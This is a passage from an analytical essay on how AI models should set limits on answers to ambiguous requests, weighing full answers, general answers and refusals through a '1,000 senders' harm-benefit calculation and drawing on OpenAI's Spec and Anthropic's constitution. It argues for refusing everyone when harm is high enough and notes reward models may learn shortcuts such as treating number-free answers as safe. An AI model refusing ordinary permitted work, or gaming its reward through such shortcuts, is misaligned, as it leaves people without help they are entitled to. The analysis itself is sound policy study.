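In the example of the 1,000 senders, suppose a general answer keeps 60% of the benefit of a full answer and causes 5% of the harm. The table gives the values of h/b (harm over benefit) for which each response is best.

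| Senders who mean harm | Full answer | General answer | Refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 in 1,000 | Below 42 | 42 to 1,188 | Above 1,188 |
| 100 in 1,000 | Below 3.8 | 3.8 to 108 | Above 108 |

A general answer is best over a wide range, which supports OpenAI's decision to train models to give one. But if the harm is 200 times the benefit, the model should give the first population a general answer and refuse the second. The request, the possible responses and the damage each could do are the same for both populations, so the right limit on the output depends on who is asking.

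This objection is correct, but I think it matters less than it first seems. Setting the limit requires the share of senders who mean harm, which can be estimated for a whole population without knowing any particular sender's purpose, which identical requests hide. A developer can also make the estimate once for a whole subject and write it into a policy, so the model doesn't have to make it in every conversation.

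Intent can also affect the method more directly. If a user says they want to blow up a building, OpenAI's policy calls for a refusal even if the information is general enough to be allowed otherwise. Both reward models receive the prompt along with the response, so they could learn to score the same answer differently because of a phrase in the prompt. They could also learn shortcuts about the response, such as treating any answer without numbers as safe, although Uppaal and colleagues found that abstract answers are not reliably safe.

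### What developers ask for

The 2025 Spec had several rules for ambiguous requests that fit together fairly well. If some reasonable interpretations of a request are acceptable and others aren't, the model should assume the best. It should tell a shopkeeper about common shoplifting methods, without detailed instructions, but refuse to give tips for getting away with shoplifting. OpenAI concedes that a thief could use the answer given to the shopkeeper, but classes this as human misuse, which it can deal with by acting against the user's account.

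Other rules in the same document apply regardless of purpose. The model must not give a precise recipe for methamphetamine in any context, including historical or educational ones. A good purpose also doesn't justify every means. If a user wants to copy a doctor's signature to speed up an insurance claim, the model should help with the claim but not with the forgery.

The October 2026 revision gives more weight to what people want. OpenAI treats instructions as ordinarily the clearest signal of what a person values.

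The revised Spec also limits what a model may do with its inferences. In a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI warns that a model risks paternalism if it "privately decides what someone 'really' wants". If a user is about to send an angry email, the model can point out that they may regret it, but it shouldn't treat its prediction of regret as the user's decision. Similarly, Newsroom America reports that users can ask for a particular perspective, but that the model shouldn't assume they want one because of what it thinks they would like to hear.

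These rules are sensible, but stating them doesn't ensure that a model can learn them. Mowshowitz complains that many of the Spec's new examples have "overdetermined answers" and don't show what OpenAI wants in hard cases. If an example's answer follows from several principles, a model can get it right by following any of them, which is the same defect an ambiguous training label has. OpenAI acknowledges that its models do not yet fully reflect the Spec.

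Anthropic's constitution for Claude addresses unknown senders more directly. Because Claude usually can't verify who it is talking to, it is meant to treat a reply as a policy for everyone who might plausibly send the same message in the same context. The same reasoning underlies the 1,000 senders and OpenAI's rule about the 41-year-old father.

### Which target remains

A model can in principle learn a calibrated estimate of purpose, meaning that, for example, about 10% of the requests it rates as 10% likely to be harmful really are. Calibration alone isn't enough, because a model can be perfectly calibrated while ignoring context, as it would be if it rated all 1,000 firework questions at 1%. Rating the 60 angry senders at 10% and the rest at about 0.4% is also perfectly calibrated, and it uses the context.

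Data on purpose is hard to get in practice because developers seldom learn what people did with an answer, and the people they catch misusing one are probably unlike the ones they miss. Developers could pay writers to pose as arsonists and engineers and label each request with its purpose, but they would be choosing the share of arsonists themselves, so the labels would not show how common arsonists are among real users.

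A policy for the likely senders of a request can tolerate more error in its estimates, because only the decision has to be right. If the harm is 1,000 times the benefit, the model should refuse whenever more than about 1 sender in 1,000 means harm, so it should refuse whether the true figure is 1% or 5%. Errors matter only near the threshold, and giving a general answer often makes them less serious there. But the policy also depends on how much weight to give the harm and the benefit, and even perfect data about purposes wouldn't settle that value judgement.

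A fixed limit on outputs follows from the same calculation and is the easiest of these targets to learn. If the harm is a million times the benefit, one dangerous sender in 100,000 is enough to justify refusing everyone. No plausible cover story or clarifying question would change that, so the correct label is the same for every sender. The model still has to recognise the dangerous content in unfamiliar wording, but it doesn't have to infer the sender's purpose.

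For less dangerous requests, the policy over likely senders seems to be the best target available. It lets the model use whatever evidence of purpose the request and its context contain, without requiring it to draw distinctions that the text can't support. Developers who train for it should expect the model to help a few people it would have refused, and refuse some it would have helped, if it had known their purpose.
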